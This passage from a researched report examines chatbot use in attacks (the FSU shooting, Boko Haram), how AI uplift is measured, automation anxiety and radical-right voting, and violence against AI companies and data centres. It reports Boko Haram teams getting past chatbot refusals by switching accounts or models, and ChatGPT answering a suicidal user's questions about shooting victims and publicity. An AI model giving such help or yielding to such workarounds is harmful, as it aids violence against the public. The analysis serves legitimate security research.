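In some other cases, the evidence is little more than a claim. Police in New York arrested a man in June 2025 for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks, and he said he had "used AI" to help make it. A suspect may exaggerate, or may hope to shift some of the blame. In the Delhi case, CSIS cites a charge sheet in which Indian investigators allege that the main accused, whom they link to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, learned about making a device from both YouTube and ChatGPT. A charge sheet sets out the prosecution's case, not a court's findings. Even if the allegation is true, ChatGPT may have provided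 nothing he could not have found on YouTube.

Wells concluded in September 2025 that there was no publicly known case in which a chatbot had given an attacker a capability or technique that would have been hard to get by other means. He also expected chatbots to appear in more investigations simply because more people were using them instead of search engines.

### The Florida State University shooting

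On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old student with murder and attempted murder. He was in jail awaiting trial in April 2026, according to The New York Times' *Criminal inquiry into ChatGPT after claims chatbot advised university shooter suspect*. Investigators have released far more of the suspect's chatbot conversations than in most other cases.

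Journalists obtained the alleged Florida State University shooter's conversations with ChatGPT from the state attorney's office. On the morning of the shooting, he wrote about his self-worth, not feeling respected and suicidal thoughts, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim*. He then asked practical questions about firearms and asked how the media cover mass shootings. WTXL, a local television station, reports that he asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and how many victims would bring media attention, and that the chatbot answered.

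Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that the student also consulted ChatGPT about which gun and ammunition to use and when to go to campus to find more people there. According to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), he based this on an initial review of the logs when he announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He added that if a person had given these answers, prosecutors would be charging that person with murder. Uthmeier is a politician, and he made this comparison at the start of an investigation into whether OpenAI bears any criminal responsibility.

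PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports a civil suit's allegations that the student asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the student planned and had no duty to warn. The court had yet to rule. A duty to warn was also at issue after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

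A search engine would have answered most of the young man's questions to ChatGPT. Newspapers have covered earlier shootings in detail, gun shops and hobbyists publish information about ammunition, and online maps often show when a public building is busy. The chatbot may have mattered more because it received all the questions. A person who heard him talk about suicide, then guns, then the publicity that mass shootings receive would probably have become alarmed. ChatGPT answered him directly, at least on the question of publicity. A direct answer can also spare someone from reading about past victims to find a number. Nobody can tell from the logs whether any of this affected his decision.

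### Inside Boko Haram

Nearly all the casework concerns lone attackers. The main evidence about an armed organisation comes from Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram. ADF Magazine, which US Africa Command publishes, describes the interviewees as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They came from both of the movement's rival factions, only one of which is aligned with Islamic State.

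Members listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among their tools. HSToday reports that before an attack, they used AI to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and improve explosive devices. During operations they asked for tactical adjustments, and afterwards they reviewed what had gone wrong. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, one team used AI to work out how fighters could get past the defences of fortified bases. Many of their questions were more mundane, such as how to repair vehicles or organise supplies.

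Former members claimed that AI had made their bombs more powerful and that commanders had learned from it to send small, well-coordinated units instead of large ones that suffered heavy losses. One told Juelich that "we used it a lot".

Foreign operatives held repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025 for the faction aligned with Islamic State. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. Both factions set up dedicated teams that put questions to the chatbots and passed the answers to commanders. ASIS International reports that these teams had between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says leaders restricted access to keep oversight.

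Chatbots sometimes refused the teams' requests. Members then tried other accounts or other models, or asked their foreign trainers for help. ICCT summarises the research as proof that terrorist groups can easily get past "all guardrails", but ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that they circumvented "some safeguards". Her study did not test whether the same tactics would work on newer systems.

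Outsiders cannot check how much difference the chatbots' answers made. HSToday notes that the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks. Former members were comparing their group before and after it adopted AI, and much else changed at the same time. The foreign trainers who brought the laptops, for example, may also have brought tactical knowledge, and fighters who survived attacks with heavy losses would have had reasons to try smaller units anyway. To check the most specific claim, about stronger explosives, someone would have to examine the devices and establish where each design change came from.

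ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the study, that parallel improvements enabled complex operations that no single improvement would have made possible. It gives the example of better recruitment bringing in people with technical skills, who then make other parts of an operation easier. This plausibly explains how small gains add up, but the interviews cannot show how much of the result came from AI.

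Small Wars Journal dates the interviews earlier than Juelich does, to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. It may have confused the interview dates with the period the interviewees were describing.

The strongest findings are therefore about the organisation. Several people described teams, accounts, training and rules of access, and they had no obvious reason to invent the same bureaucratic details. These details are easier to remember accurately than the causes of a successful attack. They also point to more organised use than Wells could see in 2025, when he called extremists' use of generative AI "ad hoc and experimental". Neves likewise found signs in 2026 that extremists were becoming more organised. Islamic State supporters were asking one another for advice on "dark" language models, which criminals sell or share for illicit purposes. American-style "sovereign citizens", who deny that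 the law applies to them, were splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

### Groups and lone attackers

An organisation can do more with an imperfect answer than a lone attacker can. If a chatbot gives Boko Haram's specialists bad advice about a weapon, they may have experienced colleagues who recognise the mistake, and the group has materials to try something else. It can also spread its questions over several people and accounts. A lone novice may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one stated confidently, and a failed test could injure him or alert the police.

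A lone attacker may nevertheless gain more from a chatbot, relative to what he had before, than an established group does. Boko Haram already had weapons, instructors and years of combat experience, so a chatbot was one more source of advice. Someone planning alone has nobody to ask, and anyone he approaches may report him. A chatbot gives him some of the advice an accomplice might have given. CSIS therefore expects a modest increase in the competence of low-level actors, not a surge in sophisticated attacks. It adds that small improvements still matter where a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, and Boko Haram is such a group.

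Neither kind of attacker needs advanced technology to kill people. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups prefer familiar methods because a failed experiment wastes money and exposes members to capture. They can use a chatbot to repair a rifle or plan a route without giving up those methods, which may be why Boko Haram adopted AI for such tasks so readily.

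Hierarchy did not prevent groups from adopting AI either. Wells considered whether ageing or hierarchical groups might fail to see its value, but pointed out that long-established criminal gangs had adopted it successfully. Boko Haram fitted AI into its hierarchy by having commanders decide who could use it.

Boko Haram still uses AI for conventional fighting, but some of the former members Juelich interviewed were open to the idea of weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that knowledge has rarely been the only barrier to building such a weapon. Groups also need materials and organisation, and those that depend on local people for recruits, resources and legitimacy risk losing their support through indiscriminate killing. A chatbot could help with some planning problems, but it would not remove that risk.

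### Measuring uplift

Strictly defined, uplift is only what AI adds to other available sources, a comparison that is easy to overlook. ASIS International describes uplift more loosely as an improvement in capabilities or results without a large increase in resources. By that definition, Boko Haram gained uplift if its planning improved after it bought AI subscriptions. By the stricter definition, researchers would also need to know how much its planning would have improved without AI, using search engines, manuals and the same foreign trainers.

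AI might let less skilled people attempt an attack, save plotters time, allow larger or more precise attacks, or help plotters avoid detection. A study that measures only whether a chatbot reveals secret information will miss most of these gains. GAO's staff, for example, saved time but gained no new information. Saving time could matter to someone planning alone, since every extra week gives relatives or police another chance to notice.

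One way to estimate uplift is to ask a model dangerous questions and grade the replies, as Tech Against Terrorism did for its benchmark. Juelich reports that the chatbots GAO tested all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. These tests are quick to repeat whenever a company releases a new model, but they assess only text, and nobody has to carry out the plan or follow the instructions. An expert who mentally fills in the missing parts can find a reply useful even if a beginner couldn't follow it. Unless graders also compare the reply with what the same person could find elsewhere, the tests measure a model's knowledge and willingness to answer more than uplift.

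In a randomised trial, researchers give AI to one of two similar groups, set both the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group does better merely because its members were more skilled to begin with. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports such a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

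That result is a useful check on tests that only assess written answers. Laboratory work depends on handling materials and noticing when something has gone wrong, and a good written answer may not be enough for a beginner. But a trial of this size can miss a modest gain, so the lack of a significant difference does not rule out an effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. CSIS refers to recent assessments in which advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow scientific tasks, including troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Troubleshooting is probably where a novice most needs help.

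The trial provides little direct evidence about shootings, stabbings or ordinary bombings. Attackers using knives or guns face few technical obstacles, so even a perfect adviser could teach them little. It might help them choose a time or place, or make them more confident, but a laboratory trial in biology would not detect either effect. Researchers could compare people using a current chatbot with people using an ordinary search engine on harmless equivalents, such as planning a complicated public event or repairing an unfamiliar machine. These tests would still leave out fear and the intention to kill. CSIS notes that stress, inexperience and poor logistics cause many attacks to fail.

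Chatbots can help more with cybercrime than with physical attacks. Neves describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records. The models found weaknesses in the systems and built tools for the theft. The AI could do much of the work itself because the entire crime could be carried out on a computer. A chatbot can only advise someone planning a physical attack, who still has to obtain the materials and go through with it.

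### Chat logs as evidence

Planning with a hosted chatbot creates a written record, often in the planner's own words and with the time of each question. WBBJ reports that court records in the Florida State case list more than 270 OpenAI images and ChatGPT conversations as exhibits. A search history would show many of the same subjects, but full sentences reveal more about what someone was thinking. Prosecutors can use the conversations to argue that an attack was deliberate, and defence lawyers can use them as evidence of a mental crisis.

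Chat records can also mislead, because novelists, students and frightened people ask about violence too. Even when a suspect did intend harm, his questions show what interested him, not whether he trusted or followed the answers. Investigators would need to compare the conversation with his purchases, his searches and the attack itself before concluding that the chatbot had helped.

Chatbot logs have so far been most useful after attacks had already killed people. HSToday notes that companies store the data on their servers and that counter-terrorism authorities lack an established legal route to it. Organised groups can make their chatbot use harder to trace by switching accounts, as Boko Haram's teams did. If a suspect ran a model offline, police may still find traces on his computer, but only if they know to look for him.

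## Fear of losing work to AI and support for the radical right

Workers who expect software to take their jobs may grow angry, look for someone to blame, and vote for a party that promises to protect them. Some analysts worry that a few of them will go on to support or commit violence. There is good evidence that earlier automation increased votes for the radical right, the term researchers use for nationalist, anti-immigration parties that contest elections. There is much less evidence that AI is doing the same, and very little that automation anxiety, the fear of losing work, income or standing to machines, leads anyone to violence. Voting for a radical-right party is lawful and does not imply support for violence.

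### Robots and votes

Industrial robots provide the best test so far, because they spread through factories over more than two decades and researchers can compare their arrival with election results. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) does this for 83 elections in 14 Western European countries between the early 1990s and 2016. A simple comparison of votes in places with more and fewer robots could mislead, because firms buy more robots when the economy is growing, and growth may help mainstream parties.

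They therefore estimated each region's exposure from the industries it had before robots became common. For each manufacturing industry, they multiplied its share of the region's jobs by the number of new robots per worker in that industry nationwide, then added the results. A region that had depended on car plants scored high if the country's carmakers later bought many robots. To remove the influence of domestic politics and business cycles, they predicted each country's robot purchases from purchases by the same industries in other countries.

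An increase of one standard deviation in exposure (roughly the typical difference between regions) raised the radical-right vote by 1.8 percentage points, a substantial effect given that these parties averaged only 5.7% of the vote. Without the adjustment based on other countries, the estimate is less than half as large. The adjustment assumes that robots abroad matter only as a guide to robots at home. That assumption is not quite safe, since foreign factories that use robots may also take customers from local ones. But the results for individual voters held when the researchers used robot purchases in North America instead of Europe.

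Those results come from about 100,000 people in the European Social Survey, a regular survey of attitudes across the continent. To measure each person's exposure to automation, Anelli and colleagues estimated which jobs people of the same age, sex, education and region would probably have held in the early 1990s, and how easily machines could do those jobs. They did not use current jobs because a man who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans a fast-food restaurant would appear to be safe from automation. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised the probability of a radical-right vote by 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how the researchers rated the jobs. According to Bocconi University, where all three work, a 2021 version of the study found a gap of 3.5 percentage points between a person at the 25th percentile of exposure and one at the 75th.

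The weakness of this measure is that age, sex and education also shape people's political values. In the 2019 study, controlling for social class and values reduced the main estimate by about a quarter. The later version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, also found that the link remained after controlling for hostility to immigrants, cultural traditionalism and fear of losing status.

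Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, used a similar method for the 2016 US presidential election. They found that Donald Trump improved more on the 2012 Republican vote in places where exposure to robots had grown more. This remained true within states and after allowing for offshoring and trade. They estimated that if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by 278 electoral votes to 260. Axios' *Robots may have given Trump an edge in 2016* (2018) reported that Michigan alone would have switched if exposure had been 10% lower.

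This calculation makes robots look more decisive than they were. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so anything that moved a small share of voters could have changed the result. The calculation also holds everything else constant, but without robots, manufacturers might have moved more work abroad. Frey and colleagues advised readers to interpret it with care.

Fear of falling into poverty may do more than poverty itself to move voters to the radical right. Anelli and colleagues cite a study of the "losers of automation" in 11 Western European countries, by Zhen Jie Im and colleagues, that suggests this. People whose occupations scored 0.6 for automation risk, on a scale of 0 to 1, were about 3.9 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than people whose occupations scored 0. The link was strongest among people who said they were coping on their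 income, and it was not significant among those who were struggling. Because the study did not follow the same people over time, it cannot show that automation risk changed their votes.

### Lost standing and misplaced blame

Robots seem to affect how people see their own lives as well as how they vote. In the 2019 study, people more exposed to robots were less likely to have a permanent contract and more likely to feel underpaid, expect unemployment and suffer from anxiety. They were also less satisfied with government and democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics. These feelings could explain the change in votes, though the study did not test this.

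Workers can lose status as well as income. Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, whose work Anelli and colleagues summarise, argue that economic and cultural changes affect politics through subjective social status, or where people think they stand in society. Well-paid factory jobs became scarcer, while society came to value hard work less and knowledge more. Gidron and Hall found that the perceived status of less educated men declined between the late 1980s and 2014, and that people's view of their own status was closely related to their support for the radical right. Supporting these parties could also lower people's perceived status, because the parties tell supporters that elites look down on them.

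*Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* looks for the same link between downward mobility and far-right support in the European Social Survey. It counts both the party people say they voted for and the party they feel closest to, because some people misremember a vote they cast years earlier.

The right gains more than the left from automation, even though workers at risk tend to want the government to do more to reduce inequality, which should help left-wing parties. In the 2019 study, mainstream left parties lost votes, and left-wing parties that favour trade protection made no significant gains. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters no longer trusted promises of redistribution after mainstream parties had moved closer together on welfare. Piero Stanig also suspects that the decline of labour unions, which used to connect factory workers with the left, is partly responsible,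 according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. He regards automation as one of many causes of the radical right's rise.

Another reason is that people do not always direct their anger at the machine or its owner. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Gamez-Djokic and Waytz in which participants proposed laying off more immigrants when a company was adopting labour-saving technology than when it was merely "restructuring". Immigrants were no more to blame for the layoffs in the first case than in the second. Participants may have understood this but felt that citizens had a stronger claim to the remaining jobs. If so, correcting people's beliefs about what caused the layoffs would not remove the hostility.

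People also wrongly blame trade for job losses. Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik found that people favoured protection from imports even when technology had caused the losses. Radical-right parties promise fewer immigrants and fewer imports, which is easier to explain than a policy on automation. AI may make the real cause of a job loss even harder to identify when no particular person seems responsible for the decision.

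### From factories to offices

Generative AI threatens different workers than earlier automation did, exposing office staff and graduates more than machine operators. Knotz, in *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated*, notes that researchers long regarded these workers as the winners of technological change, but that many now feel vulnerable and increasingly are. If they respond as less educated workers did to earlier automation, right-wing populist parties should gain support.

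Graduates who fear losing work to AI may not turn to the radical right. They are generally less hostile to immigration, so many would find its remedies unattractive even if they lost their jobs. They may prefer a left-wing party, a professional association or stricter regulation of AI. On the other hand, Im and colleagues found the strongest effect among people who are coping but afraid, and an office worker whose salary still covers the mortgage resembles them. Another reason for doubt is that factory robots hit particular industrial regions hard, whereas AI may affect a few people in every office. AI could therefore cause widespread worry without the sense that a whole town has been left behind.

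An experiment suggests that fear of AI can damage trust in politics. Labroots (2026) reports that researchers including Andreas Raff of the University of Vienna found less trust in the political establishment among people who expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. In a survey of 1,202 people in Britain, telling participants that AI would replace jobs made them more distrustful. This is better evidence of cause than an ordinary survey provides, because the researchers supplied the information themselves. But distrustful people may also turn to the radical left or a new party, or stop voting, rather than support the radical right. The robot studies are therefore a good reason to watch for the same reaction to AI, but they are not enough to assume it will happen.

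Evidence of job losses is less clear than public fear of them. IntelligentHQ's *The Violent AI Backlash* (2026) reports that 56% of Americans earning under $50,000 a year fear that AI will replace jobs their families depend on. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but it did not find job losses across the whole workforce. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

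Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence of a substantial effect of AI on youth hiring, and that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A young Canadian who cannot find work may therefore blame AI for a weak job market that has other causes.

That mistake may matter little for politics. Im and colleagues' results imply that people can change their vote out of fear while they still have a job. Good employment statistics would not necessarily reassure them, especially when technology executives predict much worse is coming.

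### How extremists use the anxiety

Extremists can exploit the fear of losing work to AI even if their claims about the labour market are inaccurate. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes movements that exist to destroy technology from older extremist movements that borrow anti-technology ideas for other ends. Neo-Nazis belong to the second group, and can blame automation on an enemy they already hate.

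Far-right users were already claiming that Jews controlled AI when Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner studied them in 2023. Antisemites can easily extend this claim to blame Jews for unemployment, because it already describes a secret owner who profits while others suffer. The code word "globalists" makes the story more acceptable to people who are angry about real concentrations of wealth in the technology industry, and they may repeat it without recognising its antisemitic origins.

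Anti-immigrant propaganda can also use the fear of losing work to AI. Someone who has heard the Great Replacement theory for years may readily believe that the elites it blames for immigration now want to replace workers with machines as part of the same plan. A more common argument is that a country with fewer jobs cannot take in immigrants. This resembles the reasoning in the layoffs experiment and also appears in ordinary politics. The argument becomes extremist when its advocates treat immigrants as enemies to destroy.

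Belief in demographic replacement is also a clearer warning sign of support for political violence than poverty is. PsyPost's *Beliefs about demographic replacement strongly linked to support for political violence* reports that people who held the belief were more likely to endorse violence, and that this link was slightly weaker among poorer respondents.

A half-joking prediction popular among technology workers is that anyone who does not become rich before AI takes over most jobs will belong to a "permanent underclass". The phrase is not extremist, and many people who use it have no political aim. But it describes an irreversible loss and leaves open who is responsible, so a recruiter can supply someone to blame. Combs (2026) reports a similar concern in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism, thinks executives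 who call disruption by AI inevitable can make people feel desperate. Someone who believes the disruption is inevitable may see no point in voting or protesting.

There is little sign that appeals to fear of losing work to AI dominate extremist propaganda. Allchorn and Dean followed a set of Telegram channels until early 2024 and found that the main worries about AI were surveillance and government control. Job loss may have become more prominent since then, as the technology has improved, but confirming this would require a new count of posts. A count alone would not establish whether such appeals win recruits.

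### Fear, approval and violence

A 2026 study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* connects fear of technology with violence more directly, finding a "robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults, as quoted by GNET. Researchers usually call an association robust when it holds after they change their statistical model. Such an association can still be small, and it does not establish that one thing causes the other.

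Fear of technology and support for violence could be linked without the fear causing the support. People who feel powerless or distrust every institution may both fear technology and think violence justified. People already attracted to an extremist movement may learn to fear technology there. Careless survey answers can also inflate a link between two uncommon views, since someone who ticks the most extreme box every time will appear to hold both. Researchers could test whether fear causes support for violence by adapting the British experiment. They would tell a random half of the participants that AI will replace jobs, then ask everyone about specific violent acts.

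Research does not clearly link support for violence to economic loss. *What Predicts Support for Political Violence?*, a reanalysis of studies from 1995 to 2025, emphasises identity, psychology and attitudes to the political system. Gallup surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that age was the strongest predictor of whether they considered violence sometimes acceptable for a political goal, with people under 30 the most likely to do so. Income made no difference. Hruschka, in *Radicalization in Context*, found that people in more than 50 countries were more likely to justify terrorism if they faced material hardship, and less likely if they felt socially connected and in control of their lives. This may differ from Gallup's finding on income because the international data cover a wider range of poverty. Hruschka also found that the patterns varied between countries.

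Feeling excluded can matter even to people who are not poor. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey in four European countries that linked support for violence to the feeling that society shuts out one's group. People's feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken that link, so two workers with the same fear of AI may respond in opposite ways.

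The link between voting and violence is harder to study. *Climate of Hate* finds that similar conditions accompany far-right voting and right-wing hate crime in Germany. This does not mean the voters commit the crimes, since both may be more common in places with the same problems. Unemployment also does not lead everyone to the far right. In the German election of 1932, unemployed people tended to vote for extreme parties, including the Communists as well as the Nazis.

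Estimates of support for violence depend heavily on the question. In PRRI's *Americans point to political leaders failing to condemn their followers’ violent rhetoric*, 20% of Americans agreed that "true American patriots may have to resort to violence" to save the country. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) put support for acts such as murdering a political opponent below 1%. PRRI's question lets respondents imagine a distant emergency instead of asking them about a specific crime.

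The same gap between approving of political violence and being willing to commit it appears within a single survey. Pear's *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society* analysed answers from 8,620 American adults in 2022. About a quarter of Democrats, and between 35% and 50% of Republicans depending on how strongly they identified with the party, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. But fewer than 3% of respondents said they were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes.

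Americans' support for political violence has not risen along with AI. *Survey shows little shift in Americans' views on political violence* (UC Davis Health, 2026) found that support was largely stable between mid-2024 and mid-2025. *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it then fell before the 2026 midterm elections, when fear of AI was already widespread. A national average could hide an increase among a small group, but the fall suggests that fear of automation is not making the public as a whole more violent.

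Fear of AI is almost useless for identifying dangerous people. If 100 million people feared for their work and 100 of them were planning attacks, an investigator who treated the fear as a warning sign would flag nearly a million harmless people for every plotter. Most anxious people look for ordinary remedies. According to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, those who see AI as a threat to jobs favour policies that would delay or stop the losses. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that confusing such concerns with violent extremism would harm policy and democratic debate.

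## Violence directed at AI companies, officials and data centres

Anarchists in Europe were sabotaging technology companies and their power supplies years before ChatGPT was released, and AI has recently become one of their reasons. In the United States, violence over AI reached people's homes in April 2026, when someone shot at an Indianapolis councilman's house and a man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's. These attacks are harder to explain than the European sabotage because no known movement was behind either of them, while the European saboteurs belong to movements that have long been hostile to technology.

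### Technology as one machine

Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23, believed that industrial technology had grown into a system beyond human control and that people were not suited to living in it. GNET describes him as the ideological forefather of today's anti-technology extremists. He took many of his ideas from published social theorists, including Jacques Ellul and Lewis Mumford, neither of whom had called for bombings.

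According to *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026), anti-technology extremists generally see technology as a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another. On this view, regulating one invention achieves little because the rest of the system continues, and a geneticist is as guilty as an airline executive. These extremists still consider some technologies more harmful than others, and their targets change as technology does. Eco-extremists in Mexico attacked nanotechnology researchers in 2011, and Italian anarchists shot the head of a nuclear engineering company in the legs in 2012. AI now attracts the same hostility, so some attacks on AI may replace attacks on other technologies rather than add to them.

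Lubrano's book sorts the grievances behind this violence into three kinds. Material grievances concern lost work, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern people's sense of who they are, for example when they feel machines have taken away their skills, choices or purpose. Existential grievances concern the survival of humanity, nature or a civilisation. AI can provoke all three, and Lubrano gives this as one reason for its new prominence. He also thinks AI has become the main symbol of the current wave of technological change.

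The main milieus in his account oppose technology for different reasons. Insurrectionary anarchists think it lets a small elite watch and control everyone else. Eco-fascists, like eco-extremists, want to defend nature, but they also want to defend a supposed race, and they blame modern industry for damaging both.

GNET distinguishes movements that aim to end a technology from movements that borrow the theme for other causes, a distinction that applies across these milieus. Eco-extremists come closest to opposing technology for its own sake. Many anarchists would presumably still oppose the state and capitalism if every data centre closed, and eco-fascists would still see other races as enemies. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* notes that even eco-radicals, whom it considers anti-technology at heart, also campaign against cruelty to animals and patriarchy.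 The distinction matters for how long violence might last, because strict limits on AI could satisfy someone who opposes only AI, whereas a movement that borrows the theme would find another theme.

### Sabotage in Europe

In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, near Paris. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) summarises the attackers' statement, in which they accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide and claimed that it worked with developers of AI weapons and surveillance for the war in Gaza and for border control. In this summary, their complaint is about the state's use of AI and does not mention job losses or human extinction.

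In January 2026 the Vulkangruppe, or Volcano Group, a German anarchist network, burned power cables in Berlin and cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. It presented the attack as resistance to the fossil fuel industry and to the power consumption of AI data centres. The group has carried out at least 13 attacks on infrastructure since 2011, so it was using sabotage long before AI became one of its reasons. Its best-known earlier attack, in 2024, stopped production at Tesla's factory outside Berlin for several days.

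Anarchist cells also claimed two incendiary attacks in April 2026, one on the site of a new technology centre at a university in Pisa and the other on electrical facilities near Bourges in central France that supply arms factories. Their statements denounced the links between technology, research and war. Of the European attacks that Lubrano describes, only those in Meudon and Berlin came with claims that clearly refer to AI. He suggests that AI surveillance may also have concerned the saboteurs who disrupted French high-speed trains during the 2024 Olympics, but he infers this from their later complaint about mass policing in general.

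These attacks mostly damage property and seldom cause casualties, although a winter power cut can endanger people unconnected to the target. A case in Rome points to more direct violence. On 3 April 2026 Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man for allegedly preparing terrorist acts inspired by Kaczynski. He allegedly ran an Instagram account, with more than 200,000 followers, that spread instructions for making weapons and called for the destruction of technological society. Some followers, however, may have come for the account's material about nature and ignored or disliked the rest.

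Lubrano believes anti-technology violence has been escalating quietly for years. He sees scattered cells and individuals converging on similar targets, rather than a coordinated campaign. He says no comprehensive database of such attacks exists, and existing databases often place them under broader labels such as "left-wing" or "environmentalist". Without a count, he cannot show whether the attacks have become more frequent or only more visible.

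Left-wing and anarchist attacks made up 46% of the terrorist attacks Europol recorded in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. These figures do not show whether anti-technology violence is rising, because many of the attacks had no connection with technology and a share can rise when other kinds of attack fall. Such violence can also decline, as it did with the eco-extremist network Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, which claimed 48 attacks in Latin America after 2011 and has since become much less active.

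### Attacks on people in the United States

American opposition to AI was mostly peaceful or symbolic before 2026. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, gives the example of activists who stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on them. In September 2025 the risk consultancy RANE (2025) judged it very likely that AI would stoke existing extremist ideologies and create new ones, although there had been only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. Two months later The Soufan Center (2025) warned that online threats to sabotage data centres had multiplied over the past year. It attributed resistance to AI to ethical, environmental, economic and religious concerns rather than to a single ideology.

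Those warnings were mainly about buildings, but the attackers in April 2026 went to private homes. Ron Gibson, the Indianapolis councilman, supported a proposed data centre in his district less than a week before the shooting at his home. Residents were already protesting about its effects on their neighbourhood. Whoever fired the shots apparently left a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers".

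It is hard to tell from the note's three words how dangerous its writer is. Russell Lundberg, a security scholar, explains in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that they could have come from someone worried about his own utility bills, who might stop if the council dropped the project, or from someone who believes that data centres are harming the world, who would not.

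Four days after that shooting, prosecutors say, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home and set an outer gate alight. The federal complaint alleges that he then walked to OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff he would burn the building and kill anyone inside. Investigators say he was carrying kerosene and a list of AI executives, board members and investors. Court filings cited in the Associated Press article *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) describe writings in which he expressed hatred of AI and warned of extinction.

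The accused faces separate state and federal cases. California has charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and attempted criminal threats, with penalties ranging from 19 years to life in prison. Federal prosecutors have charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and with damaging property with explosives, which carries up to 20. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May 2026, while the federal charges were still pending.

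According to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his lawyers told reporters that he was having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was hurt. As with Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, illness would not rule out a political motive, but it would make it harder to tell how much his beliefs contributed.

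Two days after the petrol bomb, police arrested two more people on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly) over a shot they had allegedly fired near Altman's home. Veilleux-Lepage thinks the incidents together may be an early sign of a pattern, but arrests for negligent discharge are weak evidence of a second attack on Altman, let alone one about AI.

In June 2026 the authorities foiled a plan to attack a UFC event at the White House. The National (2026) reports that the US Justice Department listed opposition to AI data centres among the motives. Tech Policy Press describes a weaker connection in an affidavit, apparently from the same investigation, which alleges that one suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group that worried, among other things, about data centres using up local water. The suspect may not have shared all of the group's concerns,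 and the White House is an odd target for someone mainly opposed to data centres. The main motive seems to have been hostility to the government, with a complaint about AI added to it.

The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* points out that two incidents in April do not establish a unified movement. But one attack can inspire another without any organisation, and Lubrano fears that others will imitate the attack on Altman. Anarchists have long used the term "propaganda of the deed" for attacks meant to persuade others by example. Months before the petrol bomb attack, the accused had reportedly suggested in a podcast interview that people should do to technology executives what a gunman did to Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, who was shot dead in December 2024.

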